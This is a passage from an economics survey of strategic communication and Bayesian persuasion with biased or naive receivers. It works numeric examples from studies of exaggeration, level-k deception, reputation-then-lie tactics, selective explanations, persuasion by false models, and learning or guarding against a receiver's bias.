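Correlation neglect is not a systematic distortion, because a neglectful receiver can end up with different beliefs in cases where the correct posterior is the same. In the three-report scheme, a receiver who understood how the reports were related would be certain of A after seeing either three reports for A or one for A and two for B. The neglectful receiver gives A a probability of 0.89 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

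The receivers Azrieli and Das study make errors even with one message, and the order of messages affects them, but there are some beliefs that no sequence can lead them to. A receiver with correlation neglect, by contrast, interprets a single message correctly and is unaffected by order, but has almost no protection against a large number of messages.

Levy and colleagues describe their analysis as a worst case. The sender must be able to commit to the joint pattern of reports and send an unlimited number of them. If there are only a few reports, each must be fairly informative, which limits how often they can indicate the wrong state. The receiver must know the accuracy of each report and ignore correlation completely. Even then, the sender gets their ideal outcome, as well as the desired beliefs, only if the receiver would take the actions the sender wants at beliefs close to the target.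 For instance, if an action is optimal only at a probability of exactly 0.5, the sender may be unable to secure it in one state while securing a different action in another.

Complete neglect matters most for the schemes that mislead. In both the three-report and the ten-report scheme, a receiver who worked out how the sender arranged the reports could infer the state with certainty from their pattern and would always bet correctly. The sender would then have done better to reveal less.

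## Receivers who trust the wrong sender

The receivers described so far knew the sender's signalling scheme, even if they drew the wrong conclusions from its messages. A sender who has not committed to a scheme does not announce one, so the receiver has to work out how the sender chooses messages. A receiver who gets this wrong can be misled despite having the right prior and following Bayes' rule.

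### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Exaggeration gains the sender nothing if the receiver understands the sender's motives. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a manager reports to investors and wants them to value the firm highly. Even a truthful report contains some random error, and exaggerating by z reduces the manager's payoff by cz²/2.

Suppose c is 0.1, the firm's value and the error in the language both have mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no separate penalty for deception. In equilibrium the manager adds 5 to every report. Investors expect this, so they subtract 5 and then halve the result to allow for the error. A manager whose literally true report would be 3 reports 8, and investors estimate the value at 1.5. If they had expected honesty, a report of 3 would have led them to the same estimate. The manager incurs a penalty of 1.25 without misleading anyone, which fits Sobel's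 point that lies need not deceive.

The manager would still do worse by reporting honestly, because investors would subtract 5 from an honest report of 3 as well and would then estimate the value at −1. If c fell to 0.01, the manager would add 50 instead of 5, and investors would learn exactly as much as before.

### When some receivers believe every word

The benchmark no longer holds if some receivers take messages literally. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) and *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) add such receivers to Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. The other receivers are sophisticated, meaning they know the sender's strategy and respond to it correctly. The sender cannot tell the two kinds apart.

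Let the state be a number x. Receivers want to estimate it accurately, and the sender wants their estimate to be x + b. All losses are squared errors. If a share α of receivers are believers and there is no upper limit on x, the game has an equilibrium in which the sender's message is

x + b/α.

For example, an analyst knows that a stock is worth 50 and wants the investor to think it is worth 52. A quarter of investors are believers, so the analyst adds b/α = 2/0.25 = 8 and says 58. A believer thinks the stock is worth 58, while a sophisticated investor subtracts 8 and gets 50.

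The analyst's message is higher than even the analyst wants a believer to accept, and this keeps the equilibrium in place. If the analyst said 59, a sophisticated investor would estimate 51, which is closer to the analyst's ideal of 52, but a believer's estimate would be further from it. The analyst's expected loss would rise from 12 to 13, as it would if the analyst said 57.

| Share of believers | Exaggeration | Believer's estimate of a stock worth 50 | Analyst's expected loss |
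|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 52 | 0 |
| 50% | 4 | 54 | 4 |
| 25% | 8 | 58 | 12 |
| 10% | 20 | 70 | 36 |

An analyst who could commit to telling the truth would lose only 4, because every investor would estimate 50. The analyst therefore does better with believers than with committed honesty only if believers make up more than half of the audience. With fewer believers, the analyst exaggerates to influence sophisticated investors, who see through it, and the exaggeration pushes the believers' estimates past the analyst's target.

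An analyst who cares only about the average estimate, perhaps because it sets the stock's price, does much better. With a quarter of investors at 58 and the rest at 50, the average is exactly 52. Kartik and colleagues prove that such a sender gets the ideal average response in every state, even though the sophisticated receivers always learn the truth.

This also bears on whether investment firms would voluntarily separate research from banking. In the standard cheap-talk model they should want to, because a bias reduces what they can communicate and never shifts clients' average estimate. A firm that can mislead some clients has less reason to separate the two, and Kartik and colleagues offer this as an argument for making the separation compulsory.

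An upper limit on reports complicates the analyst's strategy. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, no one can report more than 100, and a quarter of investors believe every report. Under Ottaviani and Squintani's formulas, the analyst adds 8 to every value up to 92 and reports 100 for anything higher. Sophisticated investors learn the exact value of every stock below 92.

Without believers, the most informative equilibrium has five grades, and the top one covers everything from 64 to 100. The analyst's average loss is then about 69, compared with 12 when a quarter of investors are believers. An uncommitted sender can therefore gain a lot from credulity, because the risk of overshooting with the believers makes the message credible to everyone else. Even the believers have a slightly lower average squared error (61) than the rational investors in a market without believers (65).

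Educating investors can therefore backfire. If the share of believers fell from a quarter to a tenth, the analyst would exaggerate by 20 and give exact information only about stocks worth up to about 79. The remaining believers' estimates would be further from the truth, and sophisticated investors would learn less about the best stocks. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the sender's bias is safer than warning the audience about it. This conclusion depends on which equilibrium the players reach. The coarse equilibria of the standard game also survive when there are few believers, but only if sophisticated receivers interpret unexpected messages in a rather implausible way.

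Banning false statements does not fully protect naive receivers. Deversi and co-authors study senders who must tell the truth but may be vague. A sender facing a possibly naive receiver should report a range that starts at the true quality and extends upwards. A restaurant with a hygiene score of 6 out of 10 would say "between 6 and 10". A sophisticated diner infers a 6, since a better restaurant would have started its range higher, but a naive diner may guess 8.

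### Lying about intentions

A sender can easily fool receivers who believe its messages, but it can also fool a receiver who understands the whole situation. Crawford's lecture *Deceived while Rational?* (2019) describes a 2003 model in which the sender's message is about what it plans to do.

The main example is a simplified version of D-Day. The Allies can land at Calais or Normandy, and the Germans can defend one of them. The Allies gain more by landing at an undefended Calais than at an undefended Normandy. Before the landing, they place a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they are heading for Calais. Their interests are directly opposed to the Germans', so in any equilibrium of the standard theory this message is uninformative and the Germans ignore it. A message that helped the Germans would hurt the Allies, so the Allies would stop sending it.

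In Crawford's model, many players are level-k players, who reason in a small number of steps, k, starting from a sender who tells the truth or a receiver who believes the sender. Some senders lie because they expect to be believed, while others tell the truth because they expect the receiver to see through a lie. The population also contains sophisticated players, who know how common each type is and respond optimally.

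If sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender sends the message that fools the most common type of level-k receiver, then lands at Normandy. Sophisticated receivers are fooled too, because most senders they face are level-k. Level-k senders think they can predict the receiver's response, so they try for the greater prize at Calais. If nine out of ten senders are level-k, a sophisticated German defender does well on average by defending Calais, but loses when facing a sophisticated sender.

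The model also explains why the Allies did not feint at Normandy and attack Calais. If sophisticated senders always did that, a receiver who saw a message pointing to Calais would attribute it to a level-k sender heading there, and would defend Calais. A sophisticated sender could then send that message and land at Normandy. If sophisticated players are common, the players behave as if there had been no message, so the sender's gain depends on some players being less sophisticated, even when the deceived receiver is sophisticated.

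An analyst wants an investor to estimate 52 for a stock worth 50. A level-1 analyst expects to be believed and reports 52. A level-1 investor expects this and subtracts 2. A level-2 analyst expects the subtraction and reports 54, so the level-1 investor estimates 52. A level-3 analyst would report 56, and the same investor would estimate 54, which is higher than the analyst wants. A sender facing this kind of receiver gains most by reasoning one level above the receiver.

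### Honest until it matters

When the two players meet repeatedly, a sender can build up trust before exploiting it. During the Second World War, German counter-intelligence captured radio transmitters belonging to a Soviet spy network and kept sending Moscow accurate information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a critical moment. (The plan did not quite succeed, because the head of the network managed to warn Moscow.)

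Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, test a theory of why such tactics work. In the theory, receivers are "coarse". They know how often each type of sender lies on average, but not how this varies with time or past events, so they assume that each type lies at the same rate throughout. The theory is called analogy-based sequential equilibrium because coarse players treat different situations as if they were the same.

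In the game, a sender and a receiver interact for 20 periods. One sender in five is a machine that always reports the true state, and the rest are malevolent. In each period the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees it and reports 0 or 1, and the receiver chooses a number between 0 and 1, then learns the state. The receiver loses the squared distance between that number and the state, and a malevolent sender gains the same amount. The fifth period counts five times as much as any other.

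The receiver's best choice is to move away from the reported state by the probability that the report is false. This distance is the receiver's distrust. A coarse receiver knows that malevolent senders lie half the time and initially gives a 0.8 probability to the sender being malevolent, so distrust starts at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each true report makes it more likely that the sender is a machine. After four true reports, the odds of a machine are 0.2 to 0.8 × (1/2)⁴, or four to one. The probability of a malevolent sender is then 0.2, so distrust is 0.1. Over the first five periods, distrust falls from 0.40 to 0.33, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.10.

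A malevolent sender can exploit this by telling the truth four times and lying in the fifth period. Against a coarse receiver, the sender earns only 0.36 in total from the four true reports but 5 × 0.9² = 4.05 from the lie, for a total of 4.41. A sender who lies in the first period earns 0.36 from that lie, but the lie exposes the sender and the receiver always chooses 0.5 afterwards, so the sender earns only 2.36 over the five periods.

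The coarse receiver has the correct prior, knows the average lie rate and updates by Bayes' rule. Its only error is to assume that a malevolent sender is equally likely to lie in every period.

In the standard equilibrium, fully rational receivers would anticipate that a sender might tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period. If too many malevolent senders did this, four true reports would be a warning sign, and senders would do better to lie earlier. Malevolent senders therefore use the tactic only about 15 percent of the time, and it earns no more than the other strategies they use. They can never use it more than 25 percent of the time, however heavily the fifth period counts, because more deceivers than machines would then reach that period having sent only true reports, and a sender would gain more there by telling the truth.

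### The experiment

Ettinger and Jehiel ran this game in Paris, mostly with university students. Each standard session had ten receivers, eight human senders and two machine senders. Participants played the 20-period game five times, with new random pairings each time, for a total of 300 games over six sessions. The human senders had the malevolent payoffs. The software made each human sender lie 9, 10 or 11 times per game but let them choose when. Receivers knew the share of machines and the average lie rate of human senders, but not the senders' payoffs.

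Human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period in 27.5 percent of games, nearly twice the equilibrium rate and above the 25 percent ceiling. With payoffs multiplied by 100, these senders earned an average of 362 over the first five periods, compared with 297 for senders who lied earlier.

Among receivers who had heard no lies, average distrust fell slightly over these periods, from 0.32 to just over 0.28. It should have risen to about a half, because by the fifth period these receivers were more likely to be facing a human about to lie than to be facing a machine.

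Among receivers who had heard four true reports, 59 percent kept growing more trusting of the sender through the fifth period, as the theory predicts for coarse receivers. Another 24 percent grew more trusting at first but turned cautious in the fifth period. Over the five periods, the trusting group earned 627 on average and the cautious group 701. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675, more than the trusting group's average.

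The theory matches these results if a quarter of players on each side are rational and the rest are coarse. Coarse senders see no connection between their present lies and the receiver's later trust, so they lie at random. Ettinger and Jehiel chose a quarter to fit the senders' behaviour, so the match with that behaviour is weak evidence for the theory. The share of cautious receivers is better evidence, since it came out at almost the same figure. The theory is less accurate about how much receivers trust the sender. It predicts an average distrust of about 0.2 in the fifth period, well below the actual figure.

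Several variations of the game test the two theories further.

| Version of the game | Use of the tactic in standard equilibrium | Actual use | Payoff from the tactic | Payoff from lying earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15% | 27.5% | 362 | 297 |
| One sender in ten is a machine | 7.5% | 25% | 355 | 297 |
| Fifth period counts ten times | 18% | 19% | 675 | 403 |
| Senders choose how often to lie | 15% | 28% | 336* | 280* |
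| Receivers know the senders' payoffs | 15% | 21% | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends after the fifth period | 15% | 5% | 353 | 316 |

*Last two of six games only.

In standard equilibrium, senders should use the tactic half as often when the number of machines is halved, and more often when the weight of the fifth period is doubled, but neither happened. When the fifth period counted ten times, senders used the tactic about as often as equilibrium predicts, but its payoff was far higher than that of lying earlier, which should not happen in equilibrium.

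The shortened game contradicts both theories. Senders almost never used the tactic when the game ended with the important period, and seemed to be lying at random. Ettinger and Jehiel say they have no good explanation, but suggest that a final period may stand out more, so senders expect receivers to be on their guard.

In further sessions, receivers also estimated the probability that they faced a machine. The trusting group's estimates rose as much after a true report in the fourth period as after one in the fifth, while the cautious group's rose sharply only after a true report in the fifth. Their caution therefore came from expecting a lie in that period, not just from the higher stakes.

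The standard design favoured the coarse theory because it told receivers the average lie rate, which is exactly what a coarse receiver relies on. But the results were similar when senders could lie as often as they liked and receivers learned only the lie rate from earlier games.

### Senders who explain their own messages

A receiver who does not know the sender's strategy may rely on the sender for help in interpreting messages. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) study messages with several parts. Along with each message, the sender supplies a "dictionary" of accurate statistics on how often some of the parts occur in each state. The receiver cannot interpret the other parts and does not ask why the sender left them unexplained.

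In the court example, suppose the prosecutor's report contains the results of two tests, and the judge can understand only the one the prosecutor explains. For a guilty defendant, both tests are positive, and the prosecutor explains either one. For six out of seven innocent defendants, one test is positive and the other negative, and the prosecutor explains the positive one. For the seventh, both tests are negative.

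Each test is then positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent. A judge who learns this about the positive test puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts. The prosecutor wins 90 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent when the judge understands the whole report and therefore knows that mixed results occur only when the defendant is innocent.

With three tests, the prosecutor can win every case. Each innocent defendant tests positive on one of the three, chosen at random, and the prosecutor explains only that test. The judge learns that the test is positive for a third of innocent defendants and puts the probability of guilt at 0.56. The prosecutor doesn't need commitment, because the judge convicts after every report, so no other report could do better. With ten tests, the prosecutor could win every case even if only one defendant in 253 were guilty.

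If half of the judges understand the whole report, and the prosecutor cannot tell which ones, the three-test prosecutor can still win 70 percent of cases. Once at least two-thirds of judges understand the whole report, the prosecutor does best to ignore the others and return to the original scheme.

Eliaz and colleagues assume that the statistics are true, though selective. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a sender who cannot change or hide the evidence but can propose a false account, or model, of what it means. The receiver adopts whichever model, the sender's or their own, makes the evidence more probable, given their prior.

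In their example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor correctly believes that all the entrepreneur's start-ups have the same probability of success, and that every value of this probability is equally likely before any results are known. Given the five results, the next start-up has a 57 percent chance of success. The entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three results matter. Under this model, the chance is 80 percent. The investor adopts the false model because it gives the actual sequence of results a probability of 8.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent under the correct one.

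The need to fit the evidence does limit the sender, because evidence that a model makes unsurprising cannot move beliefs very far. The court example shows how this limit works. Whatever model the judge adopts, Bayes' rule gives

probability of guilt = 0.3 × P(evidence | guilty) / P(evidence).

Since P(evidence | guilty) cannot exceed 1, the probability of guilt given the evidence is at most 0.3 / P(evidence). To raise it to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a model that gives the evidence a probability of at most 0.6 and fits at least as well as the judge's own. If the judge will consider any model, the prosecutor can therefore win exactly when the judge's own model gives the evidence a probability of at most 0.6.

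This safeguard is weak when the evidence is detailed, because any long sequence of facts is improbable under almost every model, including the true one. More data can therefore make the receiver easier to persuade. A rival persuader limits the sender more effectively. Competition favours models that fit the evidence very closely, and these leave the receiver's beliefs close to the prior. Even an honest adviser facing a rival may do better with a false model that fits closely and leads to the right belief than with the true model.

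These receivers seem very trusting, since they judge a model only by its fit and not by who proposed it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider receivers who demand a better fit from a persuader with something to gain, and find that their main results still hold in weaker form.

### Will experience teach the receiver?

One objection to all these models is that receivers should learn from being fooled. Crawford grants that if the same situation repeats often enough, "even amoebas can learn to play an equilibrium", and intends the level-k model for people's first encounters with a game. On this view, the sender's gains should shrink as receivers gain experience.

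The Paris experiment gives this objection partial support. Receivers played five games and learned after every period whether the sender had lied, which is better feedback than most real receivers get. Even so, the share of trusting receivers in the standard sessions fell only from 61 percent in the first two games to 59 percent in the last. Having been caught by the tactic before did matter. Of the receivers who had been caught, 36 percent were cautious in the fifth period, compared with 18 percent of those who had not.

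Receivers learned faster when they knew that the human senders gained from their mistakes. In the first two games of those sessions, the tactic earned senders 386, compared with 278 for lying earlier. In the last three games, it earned 285 and lying earlier earned 298, so the tactic no longer had an advantage. By then, more than half of the receivers who had been caught by it were cautious, compared with about 15 percent of the others. Knowing the sender's motive seems to have helped receivers understand what had happened.

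Evidence from one-shot cheap-talk experiments is also mixed. Ottaviani and Squintani cite one set of experiments with simple games of two or three states, in which players learned over time, and another with more states, in which exaggerated messages persisted.

Receivers also learn only if they keep playing. Ettinger and Jehiel point out that new receivers constantly replace experienced ones in real markets and elections. A newcomer may know the sender's overall record but not how the sender behaves when the stakes are high, and that gap is enough for the tactic to work. The sender can also adapt, as in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, where a persuader can propose a new account when more data arrives and the old one stops fitting.

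## When the sender does not know the receiver's bias

Most models of biased receivers assume that the sender knows exactly how the receiver errs. In practice, the sender usually has to guess, and a wrong guess can lower the sender's payoff by more than exploiting the bias would have raised it.

*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who knows that the receiver is conservative but not how conservative. In the paper's running example, an online marketplace warns merchants about orders that may be fraudulent, and a merchant either ships the order or asks the buyer for verification. The numbers from the paper's simplest case fit this example if the marketplace always wants verification. A quarter of orders are fraudulent, and the merchant asks for verification if they think the probability of fraud is at least 0.6. The merchant's updating weight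 is 0.7, so their belief moves 70 percent of the way from the prior to the correct posterior.

To bring the merchant to 0.6, a warning must raise the correct posterior to

0.25 + (0.6 − 0.25) / 0.7 = 0.75.

The marketplace can do this by sending a warning for every fraudulent order and for one honest order in nine. The merchant then verifies a third of all orders. A marketplace that assumes the merchant follows Bayes' rule aims for a belief of 0.6 instead and expects the merchant to verify 42 percent of orders. But its warnings raise the merchant's belief only to 0.495, so the merchant ships every order without verifying it.

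| Updating weight the marketplace assumes | Correct posterior it aims for | Merchant's belief after a warning | Share of orders the merchant verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bayes' rule) | 0.60 | 0.495 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 0.7 (correct) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 26% |
| None (full disclosure) | 1 | 0.775 | 25% |

If the marketplace overestimates the weight at all, it loses everything, while if it underestimates the weight, it loses a few percentage points. Full disclosure works on any merchant with a weight of at least 0.47, and below that no evidence is enough. With this merchant, the marketplace therefore gains only 8 percentage points more from knowing the exact weight than from full disclosure.

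### Learning from refusals

A marketplace that deals with the same merchant many times can learn the weight from the merchant's responses. Pan and colleagues measure the loss during learning as regret, which is the total payoff a sender who knew the weight would expect over T rounds, minus the learning sender's expected total. Here regret is T/3 minus the expected number of verifications. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per order shrinks towards zero.

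The marketplace learns about the merchant's weight only when it issues a warning. Under these schemes, an order without a warning is certainly honest, so the merchant ships it whatever their weight. The marketplace therefore keeps using a trial scheme until it produces a warning, which takes about three orders, and then watches what the merchant does.

The marketplace can use binary search, which halves the range of possible weights with each trial. The weight lies between 0.47 and 1, so the marketplace first designs a warning for a weight of 0.73, which the merchant ignores. It then tries 0.6 and 0.67, and the merchant responds to both. From the start of a trial to its first warning, the marketplace wins an average of 0.03 fewer verifications than an informed marketplace would in the trial at 0.67, but 0.97 fewer in the trial at 0.73.

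A seller who does not know how much a buyer will pay has the same problem, because a price slightly too low loses a little money but one slightly too high loses the sale. Pan and colleagues adapt a method that Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton developed for such sellers, and call their version Safe Exploration. Each phase starts from the lowest weight still possible, where the merchant is sure to respond, and raises the guess in equal steps until the merchant ignores a warning. The true weight must then lie between the last two guesses. The next phase searches that gap with a step equal to the square of the previous one, so the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on.

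With a true weight of 0.7, the first two phases end immediately, with refusals at 0.97 and 0.72. The sender wins three verifications in the third phase before a refusal, and 11 in the fourth. Over those 11 successful trials, it loses about a quarter of a verification in total, because all the guesses are close to the true weight. It loses a whole verification on the refusal that ends the phase.

Each phase has at most one refusal, and the step shrinks so fast that the number of phases grows only like log log T. Binary search may meet a refusal at any of its tests, and the number of tests grows like log T. Over a million orders, binary search makes 40 tests, while Safe Exploration needs at most six phases. Over a trillion orders, the figures are 80 tests and seven phases. Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than log log T.

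For a marketplace with a million orders, the choice of method hardly matters. Safe Exploration loses about 7 verifications out of 333,333, and binary search loses about 20 if half its tests end in refusal. With only a few orders, learning the receiver's bias may not be worthwhile. The first three phases of Safe Exploration take about 19 orders and yield three verifications. A marketplace that already knew the bias would expect to get six from the same orders, and full disclosure would yield between four and five.

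### What the sender must observe

The marketplace needs to see the merchant's action after each warning, but not the merchant's beliefs. It must also know the prior and the merchant's threshold, and it must know whether each order is fraudulent when it chooses the message. Pan and colleagues leave open what happens if the marketplace sees the merchant's actions only sometimes or with errors.

The updating weight must stay the same throughout. The orders can differ in their probability of fraud and their stakes, as long as the marketplace knows both before choosing its scheme. Under some regularity conditions, regret still grows like log log T.

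With two states and two actions, the sender does not even need to know the prior. A prosecutor who knows neither the judge's prior nor the judge's updating weight needs only one number, the largest fraction of innocent defendants who can get the message g. The prosecutor can search for it directly, and Safe Exploration finds it at the same rate. With more states, one number is not enough, and Pan and colleagues show that regret must grow at least as fast as log T in some cases. They do not know whether any method achieves that rate.

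Outside information slows learning much more. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), the receiver also sees a signal from a source whose reliability the sender does not know. The paper's learning method has regret of at most order T^(3/4) over T rounds. At that rate, halving the average loss per round takes 16 times as many rounds.

All these methods also require the receiver to respond sincerely. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) shows how a sender can infer receivers' priors from their actions, but assumes that each receiver cares only about the present round. A receiver who looks ahead might choose a worse action now to mislead the sender. For example, a merchant could ignore a convincing warning so that the marketplace makes later warnings more informative. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) proves that if such a receiver cares about future rounds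 as much as the present one, then for every learning method there is some prior at which the sender's regret grows in proportion to T.

### Testing for a bias

*Bias Detection Via Signaling* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) designs tests to measure a receiver's bias without exploiting it, and introduces them with a bet. A bag contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. You draw one at random, toss it and get heads, so the probability that it is the fair coin falls from 0.5 to 0.36. You can now pay $1 to toss the same coin again and receive $1.40 if it lands heads. A person who cares only about the average payoff should accept if the probability of the fair coin is below 0.46. If they decline, they have moved at most a quarter of the way from the prior to the correct posterior.

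The general test works the same way. To find out whether a receiver's updating weight is above or below some value a, the tester designs a message that would leave a receiver with exactly that weight indifferent between two actions. The receiver's choice then gives the answer. With two states and two actions, a prior μ₀ and a threshold t, the expected number of messages is

1 + (t − μ₀) / (aμ₀),

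which is 3 for the merchant at a = 0.7. Chen and colleagues prove that the tester cannot finish sooner by changing the scheme between messages. Estimating the weight to within ε takes about log(1/ε) such tests. The tests cannot distinguish between merchants with weights below 0.47, because all of them ignore even proof of fraud.

A test like this measures conservatism only if the receiver is conservative. A conservative merchant with a weight of 0.7 asks for verification when the correct posterior is at least 0.75, and so does a merchant who follows Bayes' rule but starts from a prior of 1/7 instead of 1/4. The marketplace cannot tell the two apart by sending warnings about these orders, and it should treat them alike. But if it moves on to orders for which the threshold is 0.9, the sceptical Bayesian will still ask for verification when the evidence is strong enough, while the conservative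 merchant never will, because his belief cannot exceed 0.775. A sender who has found the right scheme for one decision may therefore choose the wrong one for the next.

### Guarding against small errors

A sender who meets the receiver only once cannot learn the receiver's bias, but can choose a scheme that works despite some range of errors. In *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, Chen and Lin (2023) assume only that the receiver's action yields an expected payoff within γ of the best available. They ask what the sender can guarantee if the receiver always errs in the way worst for the sender.

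In one example, the sender cannot guarantee a payoff above 0. Two states are equally likely. The receiver earns 1 for taking action B in state 2 and otherwise earns nothing, while the sender earns 1 only if the receiver takes action A in state 1. In the standard model, the sender reveals the state. The receiver is indifferent in state 1 and breaks the tie in the sender's favour by taking A, so the sender's expected payoff is 1/2. But B is never worse than A for the receiver, so a receiver who takes B whatever the message is also acting optimally, and the sender then gets 0.

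Chen and Lin show that two conditions prevent this collapse. In every state the receiver must have a single best action, and every action must be the single best one in some state. Let Δ be the least that a receiver who knows the state can lose by choosing a wrong action, and let μₘᵢₙ be the prior probability of the least likely state. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sender can guarantee the standard payoff minus

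γ / (μₘᵢₙ Δ),

as long as this amount is below 1. The same amount also limits what the sender can gain if every error happens to be in the sender's favour.

The court example meets both conditions, with Δ = 1 and μₘᵢₙ = 0.3. If the judge may settle for a verdict up to 0.03 worse than the best one, the formula limits the change in the conviction rate to 10 percentage points in either direction. The true range is narrower, because this judge is certain to convict if the probability of guilt is above 0.515 and might convict only if it is at least 0.485. The prosecutor can therefore guarantee a conviction rate of almost 58.3 percent and can get at most 61.9 percent.

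In the proof, the sender mixes some honesty into the scheme as a precaution. Suppose the prosecutor reports the truth in one case in ten and otherwise follows the original scheme. The conviction rate falls from 60 to 57 percent, but the judge's belief after g rises to 0.526, so a judge with this tolerance convicts whenever the report is g.

These bounds are useful only for small errors. Chen and Lin show that a receiver whose probabilities are off by at most ε loses at most 2ε by acting on them. A conservative judge who gives a weight of 0.8 to the correct posterior can be off by 0.14, and the formula then allows the conviction rate to change by up to 93 percentage points.

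Chen and Lin apply the same idea to a receiver who learns by trial and error how to respond to each message. The sender can still get almost the standard payoff, and in one example gets much more. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) extends the approach to a wider class of games, again by treating a learning player as one who responds almost optimally.

### Not knowing what the receiver wants

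The sender may also be unsure of the receiver's preferences. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, ask when a tiny amount of this uncertainty can cause a large loss. In their example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified and controls which referees the recruiter hears from. The candidate gets a payoff of 1 from a long-term contract, 0.1 from a short-term one and 0 from a rejection. The recruiter wants to reject an unqualified candidate and is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified one.

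If the recruiter is exactly indifferent and breaks ties in the candidate's favour, full disclosure gives the candidate an expected payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter even slightly prefers the short-term contract, the candidate can never get the long-term one, and the best possible payoff falls below 0.1.

A candidate who does not know which way the recruiter leans can be cautious in two ways. One is to maximize the worst-case payoff. The candidate assumes that the long-term contract is out of reach and aims for a posterior of 0.75, which is just enough for a short-term contract and yields a payoff of 0.067. The other is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall from what the candidate could have earned by knowing the recruiter's preferences. Full disclosure is much better than aiming for 0.75 by this standard, because it loses less than 0.02 if the long-term contract is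 out of reach, while aiming for 0.75 loses more than 0.4 if that contract is available.

Gradwohl and colleagues prove that such collapses are rare, because almost all combinations of preferences meet a condition that rules them out. With two states, a small uncertainty lowers the sender's payoff only slightly if the sender has a best scheme in which every message leads to an action that is optimal for the receiver over a range of beliefs, not just at a single point. (If the receiver has two actions with identical payoffs, the sender must also be indifferent between them at the belief the message produces.) With more states, the range becomes a region with the same dimension as the set of all beliefs. The result covers both kinds of cautious sender. The court example meets the condition because convicting is optimal at every belief from 0.5 upwards. The recruiter example fails because the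 long-term contract is optimal only when the recruiter is certain that the candidate is qualified, and Chen and Lin's example fails because action A is optimal only when the receiver is certain of state 1.

The prosecutor still has to allow for the uncertainty. If the judge's threshold might be 0.51, the prosecutor could win nothing with the original scheme, but would win 58.8 percent of cases with one designed for a threshold of 0.51.

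### Receivers who estimate a number

The marketplace and the prosecutor risk losing everything because their payoffs jump at a threshold. In Massicot and Langbort's *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (2024), the receiver estimates a quantity, so a small error changes the outcome only slightly. The sender assumes that the estimate is within ε of the correct one and plans for the worst error after each message.

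Suppose the state x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be 2x. Losses are squared errors. With a Bayesian receiver, the sender does best to reveal x, which gives an average loss of 1, compared with 4 for revealing nothing. If the receiver may err by ε, revealing x can put the estimate ε further from 2x, for a loss of (|x| + ε)². If the sender instead gives x and −x the same message, the correct estimate is 0 and the worst average loss is 4x² + ε². Revealing x therefore has the lower worst-case loss only when |x| is greater than 2ε/3.

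With ε = 2, the sender should reveal values more than 4/3 away from zero and hide the rest, for an expected loss of 7.45. The expected loss would be 8 if the sender revealed nothing and 8.19 if it revealed everything. The best linear scheme is to reveal nothing, so linear schemes are no longer optimal, even though the state is normal and the losses are quadratic.

Massicot and Langbort prove that when the sender's loss is never negative and the prior is the same in every direction, using the best scheme for a Bayesian receiver gives at most twice the minimum loss, however large the receiver's errors. In the marketplace example, the assumption that the receiver is Bayesian lost every verification. They also compute a linear scheme that allows for the errors. It has the same worst-case guarantee, but in a particular problem they can put a tighter limit on its loss. As the possible errors grow,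 this scheme reveals fewer quantities, which can hurt the receiver too.

### Not knowing the receiver's prior

Alonso and Câmara extend their model to a sender who knows only how likely each possible prior is. For each possible receiver, the ratio of the two priors converts the sender's posterior into the receiver's. The sender averages the payoff over these receivers and applies concavification as before. In their models with smooth payoffs, a scheme that strictly benefits the sender with one receiver also does so with any receiver whose prior is close enough. Persuasion therefore remains worthwhile if the possible priors are not too far apart.

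When the judge's possible priors are far apart, a prosecutor who does not know which judge is sitting can lose the benefit of that variation and even be hurt by it. Suppose the prosecutor's prior is 0.3 and the judge's is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. A prosecutor who knows the judge's prior expects, as before, to win 62.1 percent of cases on average. One who does not must choose between a strict investigation, which convinces both judges and wins 47.5 percent, and a looser one, which convinces only the judge with the 0.4 prior and wins 38.3 percent overall. The looser investigation is better only if the probability of facing that judge is above 62 percent.

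### When a guess is worth acting on

The same comparison shows how sure a sender must be of a bias before exploiting it. If the judge neglects the base rate with α = 0.5, the prosecutor can win 75.8 percent of cases with the best single message. But that message raises the correct posterior only to 0.396, so a judge who follows Bayes' rule acquits everyone. With the standard scheme, the prosecutor wins 60 percent of cases before either judge. The prosecutor should therefore exploit the bias only if its probability is above 0.6 / 0.758, or 79 percent. If half of all judges have the bias and the prosecutor cannot identify them, the prosecutor should treat every judge as a Bayesian and will gain no extra convictions from the bias.

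The prosecutor should guard against a harmful bias even when it is unlikely. A scheme designed for the conservative judge with a weight of 0.8 wins 54.5 percent of cases and also persuades a Bayesian judge, while the standard scheme wins no cases before the conservative judge. The standard scheme is better only if the probability of facing a conservative judge is below 9 percent.

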